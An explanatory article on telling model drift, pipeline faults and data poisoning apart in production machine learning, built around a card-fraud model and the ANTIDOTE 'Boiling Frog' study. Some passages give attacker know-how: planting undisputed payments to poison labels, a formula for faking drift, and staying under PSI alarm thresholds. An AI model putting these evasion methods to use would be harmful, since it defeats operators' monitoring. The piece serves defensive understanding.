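# Telling model drift from data poisoning in production machine learning, and how to respond to each

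## The ways a deployed model can go wrong

A machine-learning model derives a rule from past examples and applies it to new cases. It is in production once an organisation relies on its results, for instance to decide which card payments to check for fraud. Its accuracy can then fall for largely unrelated reasons. In model drift, customers and criminals may change their habits until the rule no longer fits, without any attack on the training data. In a pipeline fault, a data feed breaks by accident. In data poisoning, somebody tampers with the data from which the model learns. The operator may see the same decline in accuracy in each case, but the repair that works for drift can make poisoning worse.

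### A fraud model and its daily loop

Card fraud is a good example of the problem because the operator has to update the model constantly and learns late, if at all, whether most payments were fraudulent. *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, by Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, describes a detection system based on the practice of an industrial partner. When a customer asks to pay, the terminal checks the PIN and the balance, and hand-written rules block the most obvious frauds. For each payment that gets through, the bank combines the raw details (amount, merchant, time) with figures computed from the card's history, such as average spending, the number of payments that day and the location of recent purchases. The model uses these features to estimate the probability of fraud. Investigators have time to check only a few cards a day, so they take those with the highest scores, phone the cardholders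 and record each payment as genuine or fraudulent.

Those calls supply the freshest labels, the correct answers used to train a model, but they cover only a small fraction of payments. Other labels come from cardholders who dispute a charge, sometimes weeks later. The bank counts any other payment as genuine once it has gone undisputed for long enough, a month for example. At the end of each day, the bank trains a new version of the model on the recent labelled payments and releases it, and the new version's scores decide whom the investigators call the next day. *On some studies of Fraud Detection Pipeline and related issues* (2022) also describes daily updating as the usual practice.

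The label delay and the length of the training window determine when a record enters the training set and how long it stays there. If default labels are assigned after 30 days and the bank trains on the latest 60 days of labeled payments, a payment enters the training set 30 days after it is made and helps train sixty versions of the model in a row.

Fraud is also rare, making up about 0.2% of the payments in the data of Dal Pozzolo and colleagues. At that rate, a million payments include about 2,000 frauds, and mislabeling 200 of them affects only 0.02% of the records but a tenth of the fraud examples. The model's own scores also influence which labels exist. Investigators check only the payments it ranked as risky, and when the system blocks a payment, no one learns whether it was fraudulent. *SR-Fraud* (Tan, Ma and Zhang, 2026) describes this problem in payment data from the cryptocurrency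 exchange Coinbase.

An outsider can write data into this loop at four points, and only the last of them takes a break-in or inside help.

| Point in the loop | What an outsider can write there | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| The payment | Amount, merchant, device, timing | A card, owned or stolen |
| The card's history | Weeks of ordinary purchases that shift the averages | A card and patience |
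| The label | An answer to the investigator, a dispute, or silence until the default label arrives | Control of a cardholder's account |
| The stored records | Altered features or labels | A breach, an insider or a compromised data supplier |

The US standards body NIST (2025) distinguishes attackers who control labels from "clean-label" attackers, who control only the examples, in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. Under the default rule, an attacker who controls only the examples can also influence their labels. Someone with both a card and a merchant account can send odd-looking payments from one to the other and never dispute them, so that the bank labels the pattern genuine a month later.

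### Kinds of drift

Write x for the features of a payment and y for its true status, 1 for fraud and 0 for genuine. *Adaptive Fraud Detection System Using Dynamic Risk Features* (2018) gives the purchase amount and the type of device as typical entries in x. The joint distribution P(x,y) states how often each combination of features and status occurs, and it factors in two ways:

P(x,y) = P(x) · P(y|x) = P(y) · P(x|y)

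A fraud model estimates P(y|x), the chance of fraud given the features. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) classifies changes in the joint distribution by which part changes.

Data drift is a change in P(x), the mix of payments. During the holidays, for example, people buy more and buy different things, though each kind of purchase may carry the same risk as before. The model may still do worse because it has to score many payments of a kind that was rare in its training data.

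Label shift is a change in P(y), the overall rate of fraud, while frauds and genuine payments each look the same as before. Suppose fraud doubles from 0.2% to 0.4% of payments. If a pattern is fifty times as common among frauds as among genuine payments, Bayes' rule puts the chance that a payment with that pattern is fraudulent at about 9% before the change and about 17% after it. So P(y|x) changes too, but the odds of fraud roughly double for every payment. The order from safest to riskiest therefore stays the same, and the investigators would still call the right people first.

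Concept drift is a change in P(y|x), and in its harder form it changes how payments rank by fraud risk. Small gift-card purchases from a new phone may be harmless for years until a gang starts using them for fraud. A model trained before the change keeps giving these purchases a low score because their features are the same. *Adaptive Fraud Detection System Using Dynamic Risk Features* uses the term "concept drift" more broadly, for any sufficiently large change in P(x,y), which would include the holiday shopping too.

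Drift also differs in how it unfolds over time. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (Korycki and Krawczyk, 2020) formally defines the ways an old distribution, D₀, can give way to a new one, D₁. In sudden drift, every record before some moment comes from D₀ and every later record comes from D₁. The data of Tan and colleagues contain something close to this. Confirmed frauds ranged from 38 to 90 a week for seven weeks, then rose to 235 in the eighth, 206 of which came from one coordinated attack that used low-value payments.

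Incremental drift passes through intermediate stages, as when thieves raise the sums they take by a few euros each week. In gradual drift, the old and new patterns alternate, and the new one becomes more common. For some months a bank sees both stolen card numbers and hijacked accounts, until hijacked accounts predominate. Korycki and Krawczyk describe both kinds of drift with a weight α that rises from 0 to 1 as the old distribution, D₀, gives way to the new one, D₁. For incremental drift, the distribution is (1 − α)D₀ + αD₁. For gradual drift, each record comes from D₁ if a random number between 0 and 1 is at most α, and from D₀ otherwise. If that number is uniformly distributed, the two formulas give the same probabilities for any single record, so the practical distinction is whether in-between kinds of payment exist.

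In recurring drift, an earlier data distribution returns. For example, holiday shopping patterns come back every December, so a model kept from last December may fit the data better than one from last month. *Dataset shift quantification for credit card fraud detection* (2019) discusses this seasonality, drawing on earlier work. It measures shifts in P(x) in Belgian card payments from March to May 2015 and clusters them for use in fraud detection.

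### Poisoning and evasion

Data poisoning is deliberate tampering with the data used to train or update a model, and NIST classifies it by the attacker's goal. An availability attack lowers accuracy on all kinds of input until the model is useless. Against the bank, an attacker could cause so many false alarms that investigators start to ignore alerts. In a 2008 availability attack on a spam filter, researchers added spam filled with words from ordinary mail to the training data, and the filter began to reject legitimate messages.

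A targeted attack changes the outcome only for chosen cases, such as payments to one merchant. A backdoor attack ties the wrong answer to a trigger. The attacker plants payments that are labelled genuine and carry an unusual mark, such as a particular combination of amount and currency. Once the model has learned to associate the mark with genuine payments, the attacker adds it to real frauds. According to NIST, backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that need control of both the training data and the live inputs. In payment fraud, anyone with a stolen card already controls the live inputs.

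It is less clear how much damage a given amount of poisoned data does. *Detecting and Preventing Data Poisoning Attacks on AI Models* (2025) reports that poisoning cut an insurance-fraud model's recall, the share of frauds it catches, from 88% to 47%, and its accuracy from 97.2% to 74.5%. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (2026), a survey of machine learning in finance, reports that the attack randomly flipped 5% of the labels. That is a strikingly large effect for such a crude method, and NIST cautions that label flipping may need a large percentage of poisoned records to degrade a whole model. The result is concerning, but it comes from one set of insurance claims and is a poor basis for estimating the damage to other models.

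In the bank's loop, a poisoned record drops out once the training window has moved past it. Some continual learning systems instead store old examples and train on them again at each update so that they don't lose older patterns. *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (2026) points out that in these systems a single flipped label returns at every later update and the damage compounds.

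In an evasion attack, the attacker shapes an input so that the finished model misjudges it, without changing the training data. For example, a thief splits a large purchase into small ones, or shops from a device that resembles the victim's. The methods can be simple. Researchers cited by NIST found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had relied on cropping, masking and blurring images, with no mathematical optimisation.

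Evasion and drift can overlap. When other thieves copy one thief's successful trick, the bank's data show concept drift, and the next version of the model needs correctly labelled examples of the trick. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021), a research agenda, uses "adversarial drift" for such changes in fraudsters' behaviour. Korycki and Krawczyk, however, use "adversarial concept drift" for poisoning in which an attacker injects false records so that the model adapts to a change that never happened, or fails to adapt to one that did.

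The bank's default rule makes the boundary even harder to find, because a fraud that goes undetected and undisputed enters the training set as a genuine payment. The thief wanted only the money, but the record may be identical to one that a poisoner would have planted.

### Pipeline faults

*AI Data Security* (2025), guidance that the US National Security Agency issued with American, Australian, New Zealand and British partners, frames the diagnosis as a choice between data drift and poisoning. It lists an upstream change of units, from miles to kilometres, as one cause of drift. This is better called a pipeline fault, at least when the change is unplanned, because only the way the distances are recorded has changed.

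The bank could suffer many such accidents. A supplier could start sending amounts in cents when the model expects euros, so that a €3 coffee appears to cost €300. A wrong time-zone setting could make lunchtime payments appear to happen at night. Or the file of customer disputes could fail to arrive, and the default rule would label frauds that customers had reported as genuine payments. The training set would then look as it would after a label-flipping attack, even though nobody had tampered with it.

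Sadeghian and colleagues treat feature corruption as a separate case. The observed P(x) changes, but the relation the model should learn does not, so adapting to the change is a mistake. Korycki and Krawczyk, however, count a similar case as rapid natural drift. In one of their examples, a sensor in a network suddenly fails and the whole system has to adapt. Much depends on whether anyone can fix the source. If the supplier goes back to euros, a model retrained on cents will immediately be wrong. If the supplier has switched to cents for good, the bank still does better to convert the field than to let the model learn the new scale from data that mixes the two units.

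### Why the cause decides the remedy

Retraining on recent data is the standard response to drift, and it helps. Tan and colleagues used nine weeks of Coinbase payments to compare a conventional classifier that they retrained periodically with the same classifier left unchanged. The retrained version scored 4.2 points higher on F1, which combines recall with the share of alerts that are correct. During the burst in the eighth week, it caught 9.2 percentage points more of the frauds but still missed much of the attack, because its latest update predated the new pattern.

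All of this assumes that the recent records are true. If an attacker wrote some of them, retraining fits the model to the attacker's data. NIST describes this danger in industrial plants, where operators often retrain attack detectors on data from normal operation to keep up with gradual drift in the monitored signals. An attacker who imitates the signals of corrupted sensors while this data is being collected can train the detector to accept them, so it misses a real attack later.

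An earlier version of the model avoids recent poison but is out of date if the world has changed, and the delay in labels makes it older than the operator might expect. Suppose somebody began planting undisputed payments in the bank's data 60 days ago and default labels take 30 days. Last week's model has already learned from about three weeks of these payments, and the newest version free of them is a month old. If the bank goes back to that version and the problem was drift, it will judge today's payments by fraud patterns at least a month out of date.

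## What monitoring measures, and why different causes raise the same alarm

The bank can observe drift, a fault or poisoning only indirectly, by checking whether each payment record has the right form, comparing the features with those of earlier payments, watching the model's scores, and later counting how often those scores were right. Huyen (2022) points out in *Lecture 10. Data Distribution Shifts and Monitoring* that measurements taken after more processing steps are closer to what the operator cares about, but there are also more steps where an error could have caused a change.

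### Data-quality checks

A data-quality check compares records with fixed expectations. Some of these form the schema, which defines the fields in a record and the type of value each may hold. Others restrict the values themselves. For example, the bank might require that every amount falls within a certain range, that every currency code appears on a list, and that no payment is recorded as arriving before the customer made it. These checks can run on each record as it arrives, so they can catch a fault within seconds, before the model scores the payment.

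Validation rules miss wrong values that look valid. If a supplier switches from euros to cents and the bank rejects amounts above 10,000, purchases of €100 or less still pass, even though they are recorded at 100 times their true value. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) give a subtler example from a music-streaming service that predicts which subscribers will leave. The service measures each user's activity by joining a table of users to a table of events. If some identifiers stop matching, the pipeline records those users' activity as zero. The rules miss this error because no value is missing and some users really are inactive.

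Poisoned payments can pass every check too. If an attacker uses a real card at a real terminal, the bank's own software produces a well-formed record. Passing the checks is therefore weak evidence against poisoning. A failed check is some evidence of a fault, though Huyen warns that the list of expectations may be out of date.

The size of a violation is also not a measure of how much it harms the model. According to Leest and colleagues, a failed join that empties a whole group of columns may barely affect a model, while a short delay in updating one other feature may seriously harm it.

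### Input distributions

Input monitors compare the features of current payments with those from an earlier reference window. They need no labels and can react as soon as enough payments have come in, usually within hours or a day.

In credit scoring, the most widely used measure is the population stability index (PSI), as du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023) note in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*. The analyst divides a feature into bins and finds the share of records in each bin j, which is qⱼ in the reference window and Pⱼ now. The index adds up one term per bin:

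PSI = Σ (Pⱼ − qⱼ) · ln(Pⱼ / qⱼ)

The two factors in a term always have the same sign, so every bin whose share changes adds to the total. Suppose the bank uses two bins, and the share of payments above €100 rises from 20% to 30%. Then

PSI = (0.30 − 0.20) · ln(0.30/0.20) + (0.70 − 0.80) · ln(0.70/0.80) ≈ 0.041 + 0.013 = 0.054

Analysts customarily treat a PSI below 0.1 as no substantial change and one of 0.25 or more as a substantial change. These limits are the same however many records there are, yet with ten bins and 50 current records, chance alone gives an average PSI of roughly 0.18. In *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) drew daily batches from an unchanged dataset and set the limit at 0.2. PSI raised an alarm on all 30 days with 50 records per batch, and on fewer than two days with 200. PSI also becomes infinite if a bin is empty in one window and occupied in the other,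 as when the first payment in a new currency arrives.

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) statistic does without bins. Let F(x) be the share of payments with a value of at most x. The statistic is the largest gap between the old and new versions of that curve:

D = max |F_now(x) − F_ref(x)|

In the example, 80% of payments used to be €100 or less and now 70% are, so the gap at €100 is 0.10. If no other point shows a larger gap, D is 0.10. With 10,000 payments in each window, chance alone would produce a D above about 0.02 only 5% of the time, so this gap is significant at the 5% level. The change therefore sets off a KS alarm, even though its PSI is well below the customary limit.

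With large samples, the KS test flags changes too small to matter. In an example by du Pisanie and colleagues, the share of men among 100,000 clients moves from 50% to 50.5%. The test gives a p-value of 0.15%, so chance alone would produce a gap this large about once in 670 tries. Eck and colleagues found the same problem in deployed supply-chain models, where every KS test they ran was highly significant but none of the results mattered in practice. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) cites their finding.

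The choice of reference window can also cause an alarm. If the window covers only Monday to Friday, an ordinary Saturday looks like drift. Most input changes are harmless. *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data* (2017) criticises label-free detectors for reacting to any change in the data, whether or not it affects the model, because people then waste effort labelling records to check whether the alarm mattered.

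Input monitors can also miss important changes. Suppose gift-card purchases from new phones make up 5% of payments, and a gang adds fraudulent purchases of this kind equal to 0.1% of all payments. The bank's fraud rate rises by half, from 0.2% to about 0.3%. The share of such purchases rises only to about 5.1%, which gives a PSI of 0.00002. PSI and KS also usually compare one feature at a time. If large purchases move from day to night while small ones move from night to day, the distributions of amounts and hours may both stay the same.

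### Model outputs

The bank can also apply PSI or KS to the model's scores, which are available immediately and easy to track because each payment has only one. Huyen gives the example of a model that answers "false" to everything for ten minutes, which an operator can notice at once even if labels take weeks. Tracking scores also filters out some irrelevant changes, because a shift in a feature that the model hardly uses will have little effect on them.

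Another output measure is entropy, which shows how uncertain the model is. For a payment with fraud probability p,

H = −p · log₂(p) − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p)

Entropy is 1 at p = 0.5 and about 0.08 at p = 0.01. A rise in average entropy suggests that more payments are hard for the model to classify. In *RDumb++*, Mishra (2026) uses sudden changes in entropy to decide when to reset an image classifier. Fraud models face both severe class imbalance and adversarial changes to their inputs, and Mishra cautions that the signal may fail under either.

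A score distribution may stay the same because two changes cancel out. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe a credit model in which one attribute moves applicants towards higher risk and another moves them towards lower risk, so the average score stays the same. If the bank has replaced the model, a change in the score distribution may come from the new model or from the inputs. Huyen's argument that a shift in predictions generally reflects a shift in inputs applies only if the model has stayed the same. The bank releases a new version every day, so it would need to score the same payments with the old and new versions to know whether the model or the inputs caused the shift.

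The most serious gap is that monitors can miss concept drift if they don't use outcomes. If the mix of payments stays the same, a fixed model's scores do too, even if the outcomes change. Solozobov changed only the outcomes in a dataset of 1.37 million loans and then checked four monitors, covering scores, features, entropy and confidence. None of their readings changed, which follows from the set-up because none of the monitors used the outcomes. In a companion study of about 590,000 transactions, *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026), a combined monitor detected every change he made to the inputs but missed the concept drift that left the inputs unchanged.

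Some tools also estimate the model's accuracy from its own scores. If a model gives 1,000 payments a fraud probability of 90%, the tool calculates that about 900 of them are fraudulent. This works while the probabilities are right. Concept drift makes them wrong, and Solozobov warns that the accuracy estimate is then usually too high.

### Error rates once labels arrive

Checking whether a model's prediction was right requires a label. According to *A Survey on Semi-Supervised Learning for Delayed Partially Labelled Data Streams* (2021), most algorithms for detecting concept drift monitor only the record of correct and incorrect predictions.

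The Drift Detection Method (DDM), from 2004, is one of the best known. After i labelled examples it computes the error rate pᵢ and the standard deviation of that rate:

sᵢ = √(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / i)

It remembers the lowest values so far, p_min and s_min, and has two alarm levels, which *From XAI to MLOps* (2024) gives as follows:

- Warning: pᵢ + sᵢ ≥ p_min + 2 · s_min
- Drift: pᵢ + sᵢ ≥ p_min + 3 · s_min

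Suppose the error rate reaches its lowest point, 10%, after 900 labelled payments. Then s_min is √(0.1 · 0.9 / 900) = 0.01, the warning level is 0.12 and the drift level is 0.13. If the model then starts getting 20% of payments wrong, the overall rate climbs slowly because the first 900 payments still count. The method would reach the warning level after about 100 more labelled payments and the drift level after about 230. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) gives the same two levels for RDDM, a variant that discards old examples and so reacts faster.

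DDM starts storing incoming examples when the error reaches the warning level. If the error then reaches the drift level, DDM builds a new model from the stored examples, as *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) explains. This is sensible when the world has changed, but if an attacker caused the rise in errors, the stored examples are the ones most likely to contain the attacker's records.

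ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, keeps a window of recent results and compares an older part with a newer part. If the two averages differ by more than a threshold, it signals drift and discards older results. Otherwise the window keeps growing, which lets ADWIN detect smaller differences. *Automatic Learning to Detect Concept Drift* (2021) identifies this automatic adjustment of the window as what distinguishes ADWIN from methods like DDM. An operator can also apply ADWIN to a feature or a score, since it only needs a series of numbers.

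The overall error rate is a poor guide when fraud is rare. If 0.2% of payments are fraudulent and the model catches half of them without any false alarms, its error rate is 0.1%. If it stopped catching fraud, the error rate would rise only to 0.2%. The bank would do better to track recall, but recall is calculated only from the fraudulent payments, so a reliable figure takes longer to obtain.

### Late labels and labels that an attacker can influence

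DDM and ADWIN can react only when labels arrive. *Concept Drift and Covariate Shift Detection Ensemble with Lagged Labels* (2020) describes the delay as a lag l between the time n when an example's features are available and the time n + l when its label is, where l may vary between examples. Huyen puts the usual dispute period for card payments at one to three months. With a 30-day wait for default labels, the bank will have released thirty more versions of the model by the time it receives the first full day of labels after a change.

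The early labels are also a biased sample. Because investigators check only the highest scores, their findings show how many fraud alarms were false but almost nothing about the frauds the model missed. Customer disputes reveal missed frauds, but slowly. Suppose the model misses 1,000 frauds in a month and customers dispute only half of them before the deadline. The bank labels the other 500 as genuine. Since the model also classified them as genuine, the monitor counts 500 mistakes as correct answers. A longer deadline would catch more of them but delay the monitor's alarm.

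An attacker can exploit the same mechanism. *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination* (2022) gives the example of a spam filter that learns from user reports, so anyone with an account can mislabel their own mail. At the bank, an attacker who controls cardholders' accounts can raise or lower the measured error rate.

To raise the measured error rate, the attacker disputes honest payments. In the DDM example, the 230 payments that brought the method to its drift level contained 46 errors, compared with 23 expected at the old rate. False disputes on 23 payments that the model had judged correctly would have had the same effect. A large bank labels far more payments, so an attacker would need correspondingly more false disputes to set off its alarm.

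An attacker can lower the measured error rate by adding payments that the model scores as genuine and never disputing them. Suppose the bank handles 70,000 honest payments a day and misjudges 2% of them, or 1,400. If an attacker adds 10,000 payments of this kind, the monitor counts them all as correct. The measured error rate falls to 1,400 out of 80,000, or 1.75%, while the poisoned payments enter the training set.

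If the planted payments look odd enough for the model to flag them, the error rate rises at first, because the default labels make those flags count as false alarms. The bank retrains, the new version learns to accept the payments, and the error rate falls. On the chart, this looks just like successful adaptation to drift, because the error rate only measures how well the model agrees with the labels, and after poisoning both may be wrong.

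Fake drift can also use up investigators' time. Korycki and Krawczyk point out that adversarial records may appear especially worth labelling because they seem to come from a new pattern. Even if the expert labelling them recognises them as false, the money and time have already been spent. This would quickly become a problem for a bank whose investigators can check only a few cards a day.

### Three causes with identical readings

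The rise in payments above €100 from 20% to 30% could have come about in at least three ways.

| Cause | What happens | Share of payments above €100 |
|---|---|---|
| New customers | They make a quarter of all payments, and 60% of theirs are above €100 | 0.75 · 20% + 0.25 · 60% = 30% |
| Pipeline fault | An error puts a random 12.5% of records in the upper bin, whatever the true amount | 0.875 · 20% + 12.5% = 30% |
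| Poisoning | An attacker's payments make up 12.5% of the data, and all of them are above €100 | 0.875 · 20% + 12.5% = 30% |

In all three cases, PSI is 0.054 and the KS gap with these two bins is 0.10. If the bank has set its alarm low enough to catch one case, the alarm will go off for all three, even though each needs a different response.

A better statistic would not help, because any test on this distribution computes its result from the observed records. If two causes produce the same distribution, every possible result is equally likely under both. More data would only make the bank more certain that the share is 30%. By Bayes' rule, the alarm does not change the odds between the causes. If the bank believed before the alarm that a fault was ten times as likely as an attack, it should still believe so afterwards.

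Those prior odds probably favour faults, though the evidence is thin. Huyen reports that two Google engineers examined 96 failures of a large machine-learning pipeline and traced 60 to causes not directly related to machine learning, many of them in data pipelines or distributed systems. The chief technology officer of a monitoring company told her that he attributed 80% of the drifts his service detected to human error. Neither figure measures how common poisoning is, and an undiscovered attack would not appear in either.

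The bank therefore needs information from outside the distribution it is testing, and even a count of daily payments can help. If an attacker's payments make up 12.5% of the total, the attacker has added one payment for every seven honest ones, which raises the daily volume by about 14%. A fault that mislabels amounts leaves the volume unchanged. But new customers also add payments, so a higher count would be evidence against the fault without distinguishing new customers from an attacker. To do that, the bank would have to find out who made the payments.

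Du Pisanie and colleagues describe the same limit in credit scoring. In their example, a model treats applicants with many recent credit enquiries as risky. A new lender enters the market and checks the whole population for a marketing campaign, so everyone gains an enquiry but nobody's risk changes. A stability measure responds as it would if riskier people had started to apply, and the researchers conclude that the business has to investigate the reason separately.

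Leest and colleagues tested what happens when an operator guesses the wrong cause. In the music-streaming data, they simulated a real fall in user activity, a failed join that set the activity of half the users to zero, and a mixture of the two. They then used two methods to estimate the model's F1 score without current labels. Importance weighting gives more weight to old labelled users who resemble the current ones, which is right if the users have changed. Optimal transport pairs current records with old ones and keeps the old labels, which is right if only the way the data is recorded has changed. The table gives the average error of each estimate and the error from assuming that performance had not changed.

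| What really happened | Assume no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users became less active | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| The join failed | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method did well when its assumption held, but when the assumption failed, the operator would have done better to assume that nothing had happened. The faults were simulated and the experiment had no attacker, so the exact figures may not carry over to a bank. Still, F1 runs only from 0 to 1, so an error of 0.41 would make the estimate useless for deciding whether to intervene.

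### What an attacker must know to imitate drift

The three causes match exactly because the example has one feature with two bins. In real data, they would usually differ in other features or in how features combine. For instance, a fault that overwrites amounts at random would produce €150 coffee purchases, while new customers would spend large sums at shops that sell expensive things. If the bank monitors more combinations of features, an attacker has to make more of them look plausible.

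The attacker's task has a simple formula. Let D₀ be the ordinary distribution, D₁ the drifted distribution that the attacker wants the bank to see, and ε the attacker's share of all records. The planted records must then follow the distribution

A = (D₁ − (1 − ε) · D₀) / ε

To compute A, the attacker has to know the bank's ordinary payments, including which amounts, merchants, times and devices tend to occur together. The attacker also has to know how customers or criminals might change, to choose a believable D₁, and roughly know the bank's total volume, to work out ε. If the bank also watches error rates, the labels have to be consistent with the change D₁ represents, so the attacker must know which payments investigators check and when the default label arrives.

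Korycki and Krawczyk distinguish between injecting single corrupted records and injecting a whole coherent pattern. Single records require less knowledge, but an outlier filter may remove them if they are injected at a low rate. A coherent pattern can get past such filters and cause a false drift alarm. Korycki and Krawczyk assume that an attacker who creates such a pattern has significant knowledge of the real data, and they liken adversarial drift to an insider attack.

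The formula also limits what an outsider can imitate. No bin of A can have a negative share, so ε must be at least 1 − D₁/D₀ in every bin. In the example, the share of payments up to €100 falls from 80% to 70%, so someone who can only add payments needs an ε of at least 1 − 0.7/0.8 = 12.5% to produce the shift. They also could not imitate a change in which a common kind of payment disappears, because the honest payments of that kind would still be there. An attacker who can delete or alter stored records does not face this limit.

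An attacker who only wants to avoid an alarm needs to know much less. If the bank relied on the two-bin PSI with the usual limit of 0.1, an attacker could supply about 17% of all its records, all above €100, before the PSI reached the limit.

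## What the speed of a change says about its cause

When drift, a fault and poisoning produce the same distribution, the operator can still check how fast the change came. Customers usually change their habits over months, whereas a thief with a script can send thousands of payments in a night. Checking the speed requires no extra data, because every monitor already records dates, and official guidance tells operators to do it.

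### The agencies' rule

In their May 2025 guidance, the NSA, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and their foreign partners advise operators to monitor a model's accuracy continuously. They consider data drift more likely if the change is gradual, and an attempt to compromise the model more likely if it is abrupt and dramatic in one or more dimensions.

The agencies reason that drift ordinarily begins with small losses of performance, which grow if nobody updates the model. They add that attackers often want to change a model's performance quickly and by a large amount, so an attack appears as a jump in the inputs or outputs. They cite no study for either claim, so the rule is best read as a judgement based on experience.

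The rule leaves out accidental faults because the agencies count them as drift, such as a switch from miles to kilometres. Their other examples of drift are a new type of malware that an antivirus model was not trained on and a merger that changes which employees open which files. All of these can happen overnight. When a supplier switches to kilometres, every recorded distance grows by 61% from one record to the next, and an operator who followed the rule would suspect an attack.

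The speed of a change also depends on where in the system the operator measures it. Suppose an attacker suddenly starts sending the bank undisputed payments that make up 5% of each day's total. An input monitor can show a jump on the first day. The default labels arrive 30 days later, and from then on the planted payments' share of the 60-day training set rises by about a twelfth of a percentage point a day, reaching 5% about 90 days after the attack began. The model therefore learns the attacker's pattern gradually, over two months. An operator following the agencies' rule would infer an attack from the input monitor but drift from the model's gradual decline.

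### Sudden changes without an attacker

A failure at Cloudflare, which carries and filters traffic for many websites, shows how convincingly a fault can resemble an attack. One of its products uses a machine-learning model to score how likely each request is to come from a bot, and customers use the scores to block bots. The model reads a file that lists its features. Cloudflare rebuilds this file every five minutes and sends it to its whole network so the model can respond quickly to new kinds of bot.

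On 18 November 2025 at 11:05 UTC, Cloudflare engineers changed the permissions on a database (Cloudflare, 2025). The query that built a model's feature file did not specify a database, so after the change it also returned columns from a second one, which added duplicates to the file. The model normally used about 60 features, and the software had a limit of 200. The new file exceeded that limit and the software crashed. From 11:28, visitors to customers' websites saw error pages.

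Some customers were still on an older version of the software, which did not crash but gave every request a bot score of zero. Customers who blocked bots would therefore have turned away large numbers of real people. Anyone watching the model's outputs would have seen the scores change abruptly.

Cloudflare's engineers first suspected a very large distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, in which many computers flood a target with traffic. The network kept recovering and failing again, which Cloudflare describes as very unusual for an internal error. The company's status page, which runs on outside infrastructure, went down at the same time. Staff also worried in the incident chat that this was the next in a recent series of large DDoS attacks.

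All of these clues had innocent explanations. Cloudflare was changing the permissions one part of the database cluster at a time, so every five minutes the query produced a good or a bad file depending on where it ran. The status page failed by coincidence. The team became confident that the feature file was the trigger only at 13:37, more than two hours after the first errors. Most traffic was flowing again at 14:30, after they had restored an earlier version of the file.

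The engineers suspected a flood of traffic, so the incident doesn't directly test a rule about poisoning. But they drew much the same inference that the agencies recommend, and it failed for a reason that would also apply to poisoning. Software often contains limits and switches that can turn a small or gradual change into a sudden failure. Cloudflare's permissions change was spreading gradually, but the first oversized file was enough to crash the software that read it.

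The exact timing of the errors would have helped more in identifying their cause than their speed did. They began 23 minutes after a change Cloudflare itself had made, and they came and went on the five-minute schedule it used to rebuild the file. An outside attacker would have had no obvious reason to follow that schedule. Such clues are easier to see after an outage than during one, though, and a large company may make many changes in any half-hour.

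### Poisoning slow enough to look like drift

The agencies' other inference, that a gradual change indicates drift, fails if an attacker poisons the data slowly. Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues tested this in *ANTIDOTE* (2009) on a detector that internet providers could use to spot denial-of-service attacks crossing their networks.

The detector measures the volume of traffic on every link and uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find the few directions in which these volumes normally vary the most. For example, traffic on many links may rise together every weekday morning. The detector then splits each new set of measurements, y, into a part that fits these normal patterns and a remainder:

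y = y_normal + y_residual

The detector raises an alarm if the squared length of the remainder, ‖y_residual‖², exceeds a threshold. A flood of traffic along one route does not fit the normal patterns, so it usually leaves a large remainder.

The attacker first sends harmless extra traffic, called chaff, along the route that the flood will later take. This makes the volume on that route vary more. Because PCA finds the directions with the most variation, the detector's model of normal traffic comes to include large swings on that route. When the flood arrives, most of it fits that model and the remainder stays below the threshold.

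The researchers first poisoned a single week of training data from Abilene, an American backbone network, with 2,016 five-minute traffic measurements a week for each of 144 routes. After training the detector on that week, they simulated a flood on every route at every time in the following week. Without poisoning, the detector missed 3.67% of the floods. The most realistic of the effective attackers could see only the current traffic on one link and added chaff when it was already above average. When the chaff raised average traffic on the affected links by 10%, the detector missed 28% of the floods. To make it miss half of them, the attacker had to raise traffic by about 18% in that one week.

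A jump of 18% may attract attention, so the researchers also tested a slower attack, which they named Boiling Frog after the folktale about a frog that stays in slowly heating water. The detector was retrained every week, after discarding any measurements it had flagged as anomalous. This should have protected it, but the attacker began with so little chaff that most of it got through. Retraining therefore made the detector slightly more tolerant, and the attacker could send slightly more chaff the next week.

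When the attacker increased traffic on the target links by 5% a week, the detector missed 50% of floods after three weeks. At 15% a week it missed more than 70%. The filter did little to prevent this. It rejected only about 5% of the chaff throughout the slower attacks (1%, 2% or 5% a week). At 15% a week it rejected much more at first, but after a month the poisoned detector had become so tolerant that the rejection rate fell to about 5% as well.

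Rubinstein and colleagues describe the slow attack as needing far less chaff. That is true of any single step, but three increases of 5% compound to about 16%, not much below the 18% the attacker needed in a single week. The slow attack's main advantage seems to be that no week looks very different from the one before. An operator who followed the agencies' rule would call this drift and retrain on current data, and the attack depends on that retraining.

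An important limit of this result is that the researchers ran the slow attack on synthetic traffic whose overall pattern stayed the same from week to week. They did this because the real Abilene traffic changed so much over six months that the detector did not work consistently even without an attacker. They argue that steady traffic is the easy case for a detector, so a failure there is significant. They add that when traffic changes by itself, the detector also cannot tell harmless drift from poisoning. This is plausible, though they did not measure how well the slow attack would work amid real drift.

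The figures also come from one fairly simple detector from 2009. Kravchik and Shabtai (2020), in *Can't Boil This Frog*, studied the same question for industrial control systems monitored by autoencoders, which are neural networks that can learn what normal readings look like. A model that learns differently may tolerate more or less poison, so the percentages can't be assumed to hold for a fraud model.

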